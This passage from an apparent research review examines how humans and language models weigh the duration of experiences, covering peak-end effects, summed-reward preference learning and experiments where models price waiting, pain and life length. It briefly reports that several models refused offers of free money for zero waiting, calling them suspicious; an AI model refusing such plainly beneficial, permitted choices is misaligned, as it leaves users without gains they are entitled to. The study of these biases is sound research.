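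Longer episodes often take more words to describe, and a model may respond to the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, showed models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. In the hardest version, the timestamps showed that the longer reply had taken less time, and the prompt also stated each reply's length in tokens (words or parts of words). Four ordinary models gave the correct answer, based on the timestamps, only 13 to 49 percent of the time, while two models trained to reason at length did so 94 to 99 percent of the time.

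A test can separate the duration of an episode from the length of its description by describing both a one-minute and a two-minute episode in 20 words and again in 60. Records of pain ratings need the same control, because rating the same pain every ten seconds instead of every thirty produces three times as many lines.

People's judgments also depend on how the record is displayed. Length had a larger effect when Liersch and McKenzie drew the series as bar charts. Their published averages imply an exponent of about 0.3 for charts and less than 0.1 for lists of numbers. An exponent of 0.3 is still far below 1, though they describe the charts as eliminating duration neglect. Much of the effect disappeared when they shrank each chart's frame to fit its episode, which suggests that people had judged how much of the frame was shaded. Models that can read images should therefore get the charts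 as well as the sentences and lists.

In an ordinary description, the last moment of the episode is also the last thing the model reads, so a preference for B over D might come from the position of the words rather than from how the pain ended. The tester can describe the episode in reverse order: "The final 30 seconds were at level 5; for the 60 seconds before that, the pain was at 8." If the preference follows the ending in both versions, text position isn't the cause.

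The timing of the question matters too. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, compared asking for a judgment while the evidence is still arriving with asking only at the end. They found that many models differ from people in how timing affects the weight of early and late evidence. A test that asks for a judgment at each stage therefore can't replace one that asks only at the end.

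Models' training data also includes accounts of the famous experiments. A model that recognises the cold-water study, a textbook case, might give the answer most students gave or the answer the textbook calls correct. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, checked for something similar in a study of time illusions. They read the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it cited psychological research or a named theory, unprompted, in 38.6 percent of traces. The model chose the answer predicted by the research about as often in those traces as in the others (80.7 against 81.7 percent). Bao and Srikumar caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

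Using unfamiliar material is a stronger control. A question about an ill-fitting ski boot worn for 7 or 14 minutes is less likely to remind the model of a particular paper than one about cold water or a colonoscopy. The tester can then compare the model's answers with those it gives for the original experiment.

The last of these explanations would make the low exponent reasonable. Pain often dulls as people get used to it, and it can also grow as they tire or become frightened. If a prompt says only that a pain "was 8" for two hours, the model's rating may reflect an assumption that the pain faded, in which case the second hour did add less. Varey and Kahneman told participants that the people in the episodes had used the discomfort scale consistently, so that a 5 meant the same at the start, middle and end. They also told them that there were no after-effects and that everyone in the episodes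 had known in advance how long the session would last. A tester can give a model the same instructions, and can also ask it how bad each minute was, add up the answers and compare the sum with its overall judgment.

### Failing to notice length and giving it no weight

A model could pass all of these controls and still have a low exponent, either because it doesn't register the length properly or because it registers the length but gives it little weight. Kahneman and colleagues thought the people in the cold-water study registered duration but gave it little weight because they weren't attending to it, not because they were unable to use it.

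Asking a model how long an episode lasted is a weak check, because it can copy the figure from the prompt. It is more informative to ask how many times longer one episode was than another. Suppose the answers show that judged length grows as T^m, and that judged badness grows as judged length to the power w. Then

k = m × w.

If k and m are both 0.3, w is 1, so the model compresses long durations but gives the compressed length full weight. If k is 0.3 and m is 1, the model estimates durations correctly but gives them too little weight.

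Some evidence suggests that models compress time. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked models how similar pairs of years were. In the larger models, the judged differences between years shrank logarithmically with distance from a reference point, much as people's sense of a stimulus often grows with its logarithm. But the study used calendar dates, and a model that compresses the distance between years could still treat ten minutes as ten times as long as one minute.

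Models do worse at predicting their own running time, but studies of this are less relevant here. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to predict how long they would take on 68 tasks. The median estimates from GPT-5 and GPT-4o were 6.1 and 3.6 times the actual time. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* measures the same weakness in two coding agents using the log-log slope of predicted against actual task time, the method used above for the duration exponent. The slope was 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for Codex running GPT-5.5.

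Those slopes resemble the exponents for human judgments of pain, but they measure something else. Garikaparthi explains that a model has no access to its own speed or to the time that passes while it writes. A welfare estimator, however, is usually told the duration in words or figures. The timestamp experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to that situation, and the two reasoning models in it nearly always used the stated times correctly. If models like these had a low duration exponent, it would more likely be because they gave duration little weight than because they misread it.

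A model may also distinguish how long an episode lasted from how long it felt. Bao and Srikumar gave 14 models pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which had felt longer to the character. On average, the models chose the story that psychological research predicts 17 percentage points more often than 60 human participants did. The research predicts, for example, that an evening spent watching a ceiling fan will feel longer than one full of household tasks. A tester who varies length should therefore keep the activity the same and ask separately about clock time and felt time. Otherwise, a model that scores two hours of pain in a busy ward only slightly above one hour in an empty room may seem to neglect duration when it is judging by how long the pain felt.

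## Estimators trained on human ratings and preferences

If the people whose choices train an estimator give duration little weight, the effect on the model depends on how it produces scores. Models that score each moment and add up the results can't reproduce the peak-end rule, so training them on labels that follow the rule makes them score individual moments wrongly. Models that give a whole description a single score can reproduce the rule directly.

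### From choices to scores

Suppose a model gives two options the scores U₁ and U₂, with higher scores for better options. The usual formula, the logistic function, predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. An option that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95 percent chance. For each comparison, the training penalty is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Training lowers the total penalty, so it raises the scores of options people prefer and lowers the scores of those they reject.

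Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs show people pairs of short clips of behaviour. They need a score for every step, called a reward, because the program learns by trial and error and has to find out how well each step went. People judge only whole clips, so the researchers need an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is that a clip's score is the sum of its step rewards:

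U = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H,

where H is the number of steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this assumption in nearly all recent work of the kind. It treats everyone who labels the clips as a totaller. If reward stands for moment utility, the sum is total utility measured in steps.

Researchers also usually compare clips of equal length, so their data can't show whether people care about length. Knox and colleagues point out that such data can't fix the zero point either, because adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preferences. In their example, a program loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the program gains 1 point per step instead and does best by never reaching the goal. A welfare estimator trained this way could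 likewise score another hour of mild discomfort as a benefit.

### What peak-end labels teach a model that adds

Comparing episodes of different lengths would help to set the zero point of the scale, but only if the people comparing them take duration into account. In the cold-water study, 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial, which was the short trial plus 30 seconds of slightly milder but still painfully cold water. If a model scores each trial by adding up rewards over time, the shared 60 seconds cancel out, and the two scores differ by the reward for the extra 30 seconds. To predict that 22 of 32 people will choose the long trial, the model has to set that reward at ln(22/10), or about +0.79, which counts the painful water as pleasant. It would score ten minutes of this water at +16, and a system trained to maximise the score would prolong the pain.

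People who ignore length distort the model in another way. Suppose 95 percent of people prefer a painless minute to a minute of pain at 8. If the painless minute scores zero, the formula puts the painful one at −2.94. Now add an equal number of comparisons between one minute of this pain and two, on which people split evenly because they ignore length. Alone, these comparisons would put the pain at zero, because a second minute would make a difference at any other score. The best fit to both sets puts the pain at −0.97, a third as bad as before, and predicts that only 72.5 percent of people would choose the painless minute.

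Using clips of equal length doesn't remove the distortion. Episode B from the earlier examples and a new episode, F, both last 90 seconds.

| | First 30 s | Next 30 s | Last 30 s | Total (pain × seconds) | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 630 | 6.5 |
| F | 8 | 5 | 6 | 570 | 7 |

Someone who follows the peak-end rule calls B milder than F, although B contains more pain. Both episodes have one stretch at 8 and one at 5, but B's remaining stretch is at 8 and F's is at 6. The shared stretches cancel out, so to fit the label, the model must score pain at 8 as better than pain at 6. Most other pairs in a large and varied dataset would teach it the opposite, so it would probably still rank the two levels correctly but underestimate the gap between them.

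Reward models for chatbots mostly avoid this problem because, as Knox and colleagues note, the best-known ones treat a whole reply as a single step. Such a model can learn almost any relation between a text and a score. If its labels follow the peak-end rule, training will reward it for following the rule too. Its scores for whole episodes will then have the same bias as the labels, though its scores for moments need not be distorted.

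### Doubts about the summed-reward assumption

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) said they used the sum because it is simple and mathematically convenient, but thought it might seriously misrepresent how people judge. Watching a video is an experience that takes time, so by the peak-end rule its last and most intense moments may count for too much. They therefore showed each pair of clips side by side, looped them endlessly and set no time limit, hoping to "partially mitigate the peak-end effect".

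Bewley and Lecue did not measure whether looping the clips worked. Looping helps people who have forgotten how a clip began, and it may make the ending stand out less. It seems unlikely to make them take duration into account, since Varey and Kahneman's subjects had every discomfort rating in front of them and still gave duration little weight. The looping experiment could not have tested this because every clip was the same length.

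Their method adds another source of error because it divides each clip's estimated score equally among its steps. If one dreadful second lowers a clip's score, the harmless seconds around it also receive scores that are too low. The error shrinks when those harmless seconds also appear in many other clips.

Knox and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They taught people a game in which a delivery van earns and loses money as it moves around a grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of clips. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They compared the sum with a measure called regret:

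regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the best total still obtainable from a given position. Suppose each move costs 1 point and the van starts ten moves from its goal, so V(start) is −10. Two moves towards the goal cost 2 and leave the van eight moves away, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. Two moves in the wrong direction also cost 2 but leave it twelve moves away, so the regret is 4. The summed model predicts an even split between these clips, whereas the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the first.

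Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned using regret produced better driving. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of choices solely to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the model produced worse driving than random movement did.

People in this experiment cared how a clip ended, but that doesn't mean they were following the peak-end rule. Preferring a van that finishes near its destination is sensible, because its position affects what it can earn next. When a painful episode is over and has no after-effects, there is nothing left to forecast, so giving the ending extra weight is a mistake. If developers train a welfare estimator on clips cut from the middle of longer experiences, the labels may reflect both sensible forecasts and peak-end effects.

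In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) let each step's reward depend on a hidden state that carries information forward from earlier steps. They trained the model on a single overall score for each run of behaviour. In one of their five simulated tasks, reaching the treasure counted only if the agent had first collected a key, and the model had to learn this from the scores. The paper names the peak-end rule among the biases that could make one moment's effect depend on another. But a computer program generated all the scores, so the experiments show that such a model can recover a rule that depends on history, but provide no evidence about the rule people use.

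A model with memory could fit peak-end labels exactly. After each half-minute of episode B, the peak-end score for the episode so far is 8, then 8, then 6.5, so the three half-minutes add 8, 0 and −1.5 to the badness. One of Early and colleagues' designs computes step rewards this way, from the change in the predicted overall score at each step. The three numbers sum to 6.5, matching the label, but the second half-minute of severe pain is scored as adding no badness and the half-minute at 5 as a benefit. A user who took these numbers for moment utilities would be badly misled, even though the model had made no errors on its training data.

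Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, kept the memory and also let the model learn how much each moment counts. Their reason was that people are especially sensitive to remarkable moments, for which they cite Kahneman. A clip's score becomes

U = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where the model works out the weights from the whole clip. The weights always add up to 1, because the network computes them as an average of proportions. The score is therefore a weighted average, and if every moment has the same reward it doesn't depend on the clip's length. Length could still enter through the rewards, since each depends on everything that came before it, but the formula gives length no role of its own. With clips of equal length, this costs the model nothing in training.

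With labels from real people, Preference Transformer usually did better than the standard model, which sums rewards. Simulated robots trained on Preference Transformer's rewards averaged 49 points in maze tasks, compared with 20 for the standard model and 59 for the true reward. In walking tasks, the averages were 84, 62 and 84, and in robot-arm tasks, the success rates were 75, 73 and 79 percent. A model with memory but no learned weights averaged 24, 71 and 69 on the same three groups of tasks, so the weights may have helped, though the two models also use different kinds of network. Better robot control is only indirect evidence that people weight moments unequally, and it does not show how they treat length.

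### Work since 2025

Most researchers still use the sum of a clip's step rewards, as Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) say in *SP3O*, citing Knox and colleagues' evidence that the final state also matters. Their formula adds an estimate of how well the program would do from the clip's last step onwards. People need only guess how the behaviour they are watching will continue, whereas the regret formula requires them to know the best possible play. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the combined step rewards but also collects people's reasons for preferring a clip. It acknowledges that comparisons between clips don't determine a unique reward for each step. The reasons could reveal a peak-end effect if people said they chose a clip for its ending.

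Another approach is to train the people who give the ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes lessons in which people learn to calculate regret and then practise on pairs of clips, with feedback on whether their preferences are correct. The instructions warn them not to pick a path just because it has the higher score so far. A similar course could teach people to judge total pain by multiplying intensity by time. Their labels would then be more suitable for a hedonic calculation, but would no longer show how people judge without training.

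*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids choosing between the sum and regret formulas by comparing only complete runs that begin and end in the same state. The two formulas agree for such runs if chance plays no part in what follows each action. The study simulated its labels, but the design could be useful with real people. If two episodes leave someone in the same position and people still prefer the one with the milder last minute, expectations about the future can't explain the preference.

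*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections by 120 people to learn how they value a robot's behaviour before and after they intervene. One hypothesis, based loosely on the peak-end rule, is that perceived value rises to a peak and then falls until the person intervenes. This hypothesis is about how value changes from moment to moment, so even strong support for it wouldn't show that people judge a whole episode by its peak and end.

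Wang and Fitzgerald's method also discards length, in two ways. It scores a stretch of behaviour by the average value of its steps, and before comparing a correction with the robot's original plan step by step, it rescales both to 30 points. This is reasonable for finding out what a person wants a robot to do, but a welfare estimator built the same way would give a minute and an hour of steady pain the same score.

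### A utility function for described experiences

The utilitarianism part of Hendrycks and colleagues' ETHICS dataset is the clearest example of a utility function learned from described experiences. The model scores each scenario, which is at most 64 tokens long, as a whole rather than summing over steps, and it is trained with the logistic formula above. Workers ranked scenarios by pleasantness from a typical American's point of view, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept a ranking only if a majority of seven other workers agreed. To make some comparisons closer, they collected sets of scenarios with the same first sentence.

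Workers were not asked for pairs that differed only in duration. They could mention time, so some pairs probably do differ in duration, but the agreement check would tend to remove these if workers disagreed about whether duration mattered. A model could do well on the dataset without learning anything about duration. The best model tested, ALBERT-xxlarge, ranked 82 percent of ordinary test pairs correctly and 67 percent of a harder set.

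The published scores do show how one of the models, RoBERTa-large, handled amounts.

| Scenario | Learned utility |
|---|---|
| I won $100,000 | 15.2 |
| I won $101,000 | 14.9 |
| I won $101,101 | 11.5 |
| I saved 1,000 people's lives today | 8.8 |
| I saved 1,000,000 people's lives today | 9.338 |
| I saw a starving child in Nigeria | −10.9 |
| I saw lots of starving people in Nigeria | −7.8 |

The money scores are wrong. By the logistic formula, the gap between the first and third prizes means about 98 percent of people would find the smaller prize more pleasant. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "absurd" and say the model sometimes shows scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond too little to the size of an outcome.

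The scores for saving lives are easier to defend. The workers judged how pleasant a scenario was for the person in it, and saving a million lives may not feel a thousand times better to the rescuer than saving a thousand. The scores for starvation likewise concern the person who saw it, not the people starving. Using these scores to compare the benefits to everyone affected would apply the model to something it wasn't trained to predict.

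These errors concern money and numbers of people, so they don't establish duration neglect. But the training method gives reason to expect errors with any quantity, including time, because a ranking shows which scenario is better but not by how much. If workers rank an hour of pain as worse than a minute, and a day as worse than an hour, the model can fit both rankings by scoring the minute −1, the hour −1.1 and the day −1.2.

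In principle, the logistic formula can recover the sizes of such gaps from how often people disagree, since a preference shared by 95 percent of people implies a larger gap than one shared by 60 percent. Knox and colleagues prove that, for the summed model, perfectly consistent choices may not contain enough information to recover the best course of action. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately removed much of the disagreement so that the dataset would be unambiguous, which allows a fairer test of ranking but leaves less information about how much worse one experience is than another.

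### Ratings and the comments that explain them

An estimator that reproduces human ratings perfectly may still be estimating the wrong thing. A study of baseball fans raises this problem because each fan gave both a rating and a written account of the same day. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), who work at the data company Dimension Labs, had GPT models read 9,961 comments and predict each fan's rating of the experience from 0 to 10. They prompted the models rather than training them on the ratings, but they measured success by agreement with the fans' ratings.

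The best combination was GPT-4.1 with a prompt that told it to look for an overall verdict and not to give minor complaints too much weight. It predicted 39 percent of ratings exactly and 69 percent to within one point. A plainer prompt achieved 36 and 67 percent. When the best combination missed by more than a point, its prediction was too low 86 percent of the time. One fan gave the day a 10 and wrote that everything was great, but complained about paying $40 for parking. The model predicted a 5, according to *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, the team's earlier study of the same surveys.

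The survey asked for the rating and immediately followed it with "Please tell us why you selected that number," so forgetting can't explain the gap. Hong and colleagues argue that a comment records the incidents that come to mind most easily, while a rating reflects the fan's mood and the peak and end of the day. They accept that the gap may also arise partly because the models learned from online reviews that complaints go with low scores, or because fans rate generously out of love for the team.

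The study doesn't test the peak-end explanation. It has no record of how fans felt during the game and didn't vary how long anything lasted. The explanation could also predict the opposite result, because fans are likely to write about an intense, memorable incident, and the comment would then reflect the peak more than the rating does.

The earlier study contains slight evidence against a strong effect of endings. Fans also rated seven parts of their visit, and getting out of the car park had the weakest correlation with the overall rating, at 0.28, compared with 0.57 for the staff. Under the peak-end rule, we might expect leaving the car park to count for more because it comes near the end of the visit, but some fans may have thought the experience ended with the game.

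If a team wants to predict how satisfied a fan will say they are, a welfare estimator should match the fan's rating. If it wants to find out what went wrong, the fan's comment is more useful. Neither is a good target for a hedonic calculation. Suppose a fan spends 150 minutes enjoying a game at +3 per minute and 30 minutes in a queue at −4 per minute. The total is 450 − 120 = +330. An estimator that relies on a comment about the queue misses most of the pleasure. One that matches the rating may do better, but the rating also includes the fan's loyalty to the team, and it may not change if the game runs for another hour, even though that hour would add 180 to the total.

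*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* questions whether perfect agreement with the ratings is the right goal, because the comments contain information that the ratings leave out. Both the ratings and the comments also leave out most of what an estimator of total utility needs. A better training target would be timestamped reports that people make during the experience, like those the colonoscopy patients gave every 60 seconds. A model could learn to predict how each moment felt, and ordinary code could then multiply each prediction by its duration and add the results.

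## Experiments in which language models rate and price outcomes

The way to learn how a prompted estimator treats length is to vary the length and see how its judgments change, because nobody fits the estimator to a set of pleasantness rankings that others can inspect. Three experiments come close to doing this. Marks and Vollberg had models rate sums of money and left length out. Cedro and colleagues had models put a price on waiting, hunger and pain. They varied the minutes of waiting and hunger but published exact prices for only one length. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, varied length throughout, as the age at which a person died.

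### Ratings of money

Marks and Vollberg told each model that it had an even chance of winning a stated amount in a guessing game, and asked how it would feel if it won. Other prompts did the same for losses. The model had to answer with a single number between −50 and +50, and the 20 amounts ran from £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times and fitted a power curve to its ratings. The curve has the same form as J ∝ T^k, with pounds in place of minutes.

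When each prompt contained only one amount, the nine instruction-tuned models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. For losses, gpt-5-nano's exponent was 0.17, which means a £12 loss would be rated about 1.5 times as bad as a £1 loss, and a sixtyfold increase from 20p to £12 would only double the rating. The standard estimate for people is 0.88, but it comes from choices between gambles, not ratings of feelings.

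The limits of the scale explain some of this insensitivity to the amount won or lost. GPT-4o-mini rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate a £12 win higher. But it rated every loss from 20p to £12 at about −30. The limits of the scale can't explain those equal ratings, because the larger losses could have been rated up to 20 points lower.

Llama 3.1 405B, a base model (one trained only to continue text), had an exponent of about 0.07 in an earlier run with slightly different prompts. The flat curve therefore doesn't seem to come only from the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

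Most of the models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in the original experiment rated the two about equally. Gemini-3-flash's fitted curves put winning £1 at +37.7 and losing £1 at −13.4. A program that added these ratings would record a net benefit of 24.3 for someone who won a pound and then lost it.

### Rating amounts alone and together

Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models further, changing how much each could compare one amount with another.

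| Exponent | One amount per prompt | Earlier ratings in view | All amounts in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kimi-k2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| kimi-k2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| gpt-5-nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| gpt-5-nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

When the whole list was in one prompt, gpt-5-nano rated the £12 loss about 11 times as bad as the £1 loss. The same two models also rated percentage moves in share prices. Their exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for moves rated alone, 0.52 to 0.68 for moves rated with earlier ratings visible, and 0.98 to 0.99 for moves rated together.

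Psychologists call judging each case alone "separate evaluation" and judging several side by side "joint evaluation". People's judgments shift in a similar way between the two, because a quantity that is hard to judge alone becomes usable once people can compare it with something. Kahneman objected on these grounds to experiments in which the same people judged pains of many different lengths.

A model can produce an exponent near 1 by repeating the amounts it is given, without weighing them. In 25 of its 30 joint runs, gpt-5-nano returned each amount as a whole number, such as +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. That is defensible for money, but it would invalidate a test of duration. A model that answered "60" for an hour of pain and "10" for ten minutes would have a duration exponent of exactly 1, yet it would give an hour of itching the same score as an hour of agony. A joint test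 therefore has to vary intensity as well as duration.

The joint prompt also asked for a numbered list of ratings, which could itself encourage a model to spread its answers across the scale. The runs with earlier ratings in view are better evidence that comparison matters, because the model still gave one rating at a time. But in some of those runs ratings rose almost in proportion to the amount, and in others they hardly rose at all. Someone who scores hundreds of cases in one long conversation may get the same instability.

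### From pounds to minutes

These results matter for duration because someone adding up the suffering in thousands of case reports will often put each report in its own prompt, the condition in which the models had the lowest exponents. If their ratings scaled with minutes as they did with pounds, at an exponent of 0.17, the models would rate an hour of steady pain only twice as bad as one minute of it, and a side-by-side test would not reveal the problem.

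The idea that models rate minutes of pain as they rate pounds is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. The flat ratings of money may not be mistakes, because Marks and Vollberg asked how a win or loss would feel, and few people would expect £12 to feel 12 times as good as £1. But if pain stays at a constant level, the total amount of pain doubles when its duration doubles, and a model could have learned this difference. A description of pain can also include both a level and a duration for the model to multiply, whereas a sum of money is a single number.

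The conjecture could also be too optimistic. People who write about a bad dental visit may say more about the worst moment than about how long it lasted, and a model that learned from such accounts could have a lower exponent for time than for money. The models' exponents for money are similar to the human exponents for duration, 0.1 to 0.2, but this isn't evidence for or against the conjecture because the exponents concern different quantities.

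An informal test of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, came a little closer to varying time. The model estimated what percentage of revenue a company should spend to solve a problem that kept each affected employee from working one day a week. Its answers showed scope insensitivity, rising much less than proportionally with the share of the workforce affected and not rising at all above 25 percent. When the problem instead kept affected employees from working at all, the model gave almost the same answers as it did for one lost day a week.

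Letting the model write out its reasoning did not help. Asking all the questions in the same chat did help, as Marks and Vollberg later found for money. The test used one old model and a few prompts. It also concerned a company's spending, which has sensible limits, and lost working days rather than days of suffering.

Newer models may do better. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a published survey about how much a household would pay for cleaner water. Economic theory predicts that people will pay more for a larger improvement, and that fewer will agree to pay when the price is higher. Two older models failed the most basic test at a household income of $75,000, while the two newest passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score. To pass the test of scope, however, a model only has to be willing to pay more for a larger improvement.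 A model with a duration exponent of 0.2 would pass a similar test for length, because it would rate longer pains as worse.

### The price of an hour

Cedro and colleagues had the models act as an assistant who makes decisions for a user. In one scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting a stated number of minutes. In another, a food delivery will come late and there is nothing to eat at home. In the pain scenario, the user receives an electric shock at a stated percentage of the maximum they will tolerate.

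Cedro and colleagues repeated each offer to six models, all now old, with rewards from €0.10 to €1,000. They estimated the reward at which each model would accept half the time, and called it the price of the inconvenience.

| Model | 60 minutes' wait | 60 minutes' hunger | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
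| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

The price of an hour's wait varied more than fiftyfold between models. Every model except Mixtral priced an hour of waiting for food higher than an hour in a waiting room, so the prices do vary with how unpleasant the time would be.

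There is much less evidence on length. Cedro and colleagues ran the waiting scenario at many lengths and report that Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. Their abstract gives a more extreme example, €1 for ten hours. Llama's price for one hour was €0.96, so its price hardly rose when the wait became five times as long, which implies an exponent close to zero. Gemini's price for one hour was €0.20, but its exponent is harder to determine because an accepted offer sets only an upper limit on the price. If its price for five hours was the full €1, the price rose in proportion to length. If it was less, the exponent was lower.

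Llama's prices may not reflect the value of time at all. The price was €0.96 whether the wait was to see a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. The prompt stated each offer as a number of euros and a number of cents, and €0.96 is close to the point where the number of euros changes from 0 to 1. Accepting any offer of at least one euro would produce the same results.

The pain scenario did not vary the length of the shock, but it shows that a model can also be insensitive to intensity. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock below roughly 67 percent of the user's tolerance. If a model's price stays the same as an episode gets longer, testers should therefore check whether it also stays the same as the pain gets worse.

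Most of the models also behaved oddly when the wait was zero. An assistant should accept €1,000 for waiting no minutes, but many refused such offers, and when Cedro and colleagues asked why, the answers often described free money as suspicious. The natural starting point for measuring an exponent is a price of zero for zero minutes, which these refusals make unusable for those models. Asking for written reasoning reduced or removed most of the refusals. It also lowered every model's price for an hour's wait, with Mixtral's falling from €7.95 to €0.55.

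Other small changes had even larger effects. Llama's price rose from €0.96 to more than €1,000 when Cedro and colleagues asked in Chinese. If wording can change prices this much, a tester can't estimate the effect of duration by comparing prices from differently worded prompts.

In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of question to five newer models. They told each model which of 193 countries the user lived in and offered between $1 and $25 for a 60-minute delay. The models still disagreed widely. For users in Europe, GLM-5.2 accepted an average of $6.30 across three wordings, and Mistral Large 3 accepted $18.50. With one wording, Mistral's price was $25 in every country. Every delay was 60 minutes, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of a delay's length.

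Their results show why a price is a poor measure of welfare. GLM-5.2's average price for African users was $1.10, less than a fifth of its European average, and differences in mean income explained over 80 percent of the variation in its prices. People with less money will often accept less of it for an unpleasant hour, even though the hour is no less unpleasant for them. A hedonic calculation based on these prices would therefore give less weight to poor people's discomfort.

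Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) varied duration in *Valuing Time in Silicon* by asking GPT-4o to rank 13 driving routes that took between 10 and 60 minutes and had different tolls. They used the rankings to work out how much the model would pay to save an hour. With tolls taken from an earlier study of people, the average was $7.92. The people in that study had valued an hour at $6.02 to $10.56, adjusted for inflation.

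This close match does not show that GPT-4o counts every minute equally, because Yan and colleagues assumed that it does. Their formula for the appeal of a route is

U = β₁ × cost + β₂ × time + β₃ × trucks,

where the last term marks whether there are trucks on the road. The value of an hour is the ratio of β₂ to β₁, and it's the same for the first ten minutes as for the last. To test that assumption, they could have replaced time with time^k and estimated k from the same rankings. Even then, the model saw all 13 routes together, which is the condition most likely to produce an exponent near 1.

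The value GPT-4o placed on time also depended on the prices it was offered. Yan and colleagues repeated the task with higher tolls, so that saving an hour cost $48.50 on average instead of $6.60. According to their fitted equations, GPT-4o's value of an hour on a business trip rose from about $8 to about $43 for a woman in her twenties with a degree and a wage of $25 an hour. People also value time more when saving it costs more, so the model resembles people in this respect too, but its valuations don't measure anything fixed about the experience.

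### Choices between whole lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues showed pairs of life stories to a sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4 and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each of the 28 basic stories described a person's work, family, interests and death in three to five paragraphs. For each story in a pair, they drew the age at death at random from 60 to 90 and varied household income by up to a third above or below a typical figure. They weighted the human sample to resemble the adult population and analysed 29,748 human choices. GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs twice, once by giving a single letter and once after reasoning.

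People and the model both clearly preferred longer lives. In Diener and colleagues' study, people who read biographies found a very happy life of 60 years no more desirable than one of 30. Those readers rated a life, whereas Abdel Haq and colleagues' respondents compared two lives and chose one for themselves. Length may have mattered more to the respondents because they were comparing lives, and perhaps also because few people want to die at 60.

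The next table gives the weight of income and length of life in GPT-5.4's choices, with the weight in people's choices set to 1.

| | People | GPT-5.4, single letter | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Length of life | 1 | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Length relative to income | 1 | 1.44 | 2.26 |

When it answered directly, GPT-5.4 would give up 44 percent more income for extra years than people would, but this difference could be due to chance. After reasoning, it would give up 126 percent more than people would, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

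These weights don't reveal a duration exponent. Suppose a judge scores a life of T years with income y as

W = T^k × y^e.

The judge prefers the first of two lives when

k × log(T₁/T₂) + e × log(y₁/y₂) > 0.

Choices can reveal the ratio of k to e but not k itself, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which life a judge prefers. A judge who counts every year fully, with k = 1 and e = 0.5, makes the same choices as one with k = 0.2 and e = 0.1. Both prefer 90 years on $50,000 to 60 years on $100,000, though the first scores the longer life 6 percent higher and the second only about 1 percent higher. GPT-5.4's higher ratio could therefore mean that it gives more weight to years than people do, or less weight to income.

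Agreement with people doesn't show that a model weighs duration properly, because a model that agreed with them perfectly would also copy any duration neglect in their judgments. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a randomly chosen person's choice better than another person's choice did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between people. This is partly because the model's answers are less noisy.

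For the same reason, a model that disagrees with people isn't necessarily wrong. Abdel Haq and colleagues treat the 126 percent gap as a sign that reasoning made the model worse at recovering human values, and suggest that such trade-offs may depend more on intuition than on deliberation. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict what people will choose. But if people undervalue years of life, the model's reasoned answers could be closer to total utility than its direct ones. Abdel Haq and colleagues also say they can't be certain whether language models recover preferences or copy systematic biases that look like preferences.

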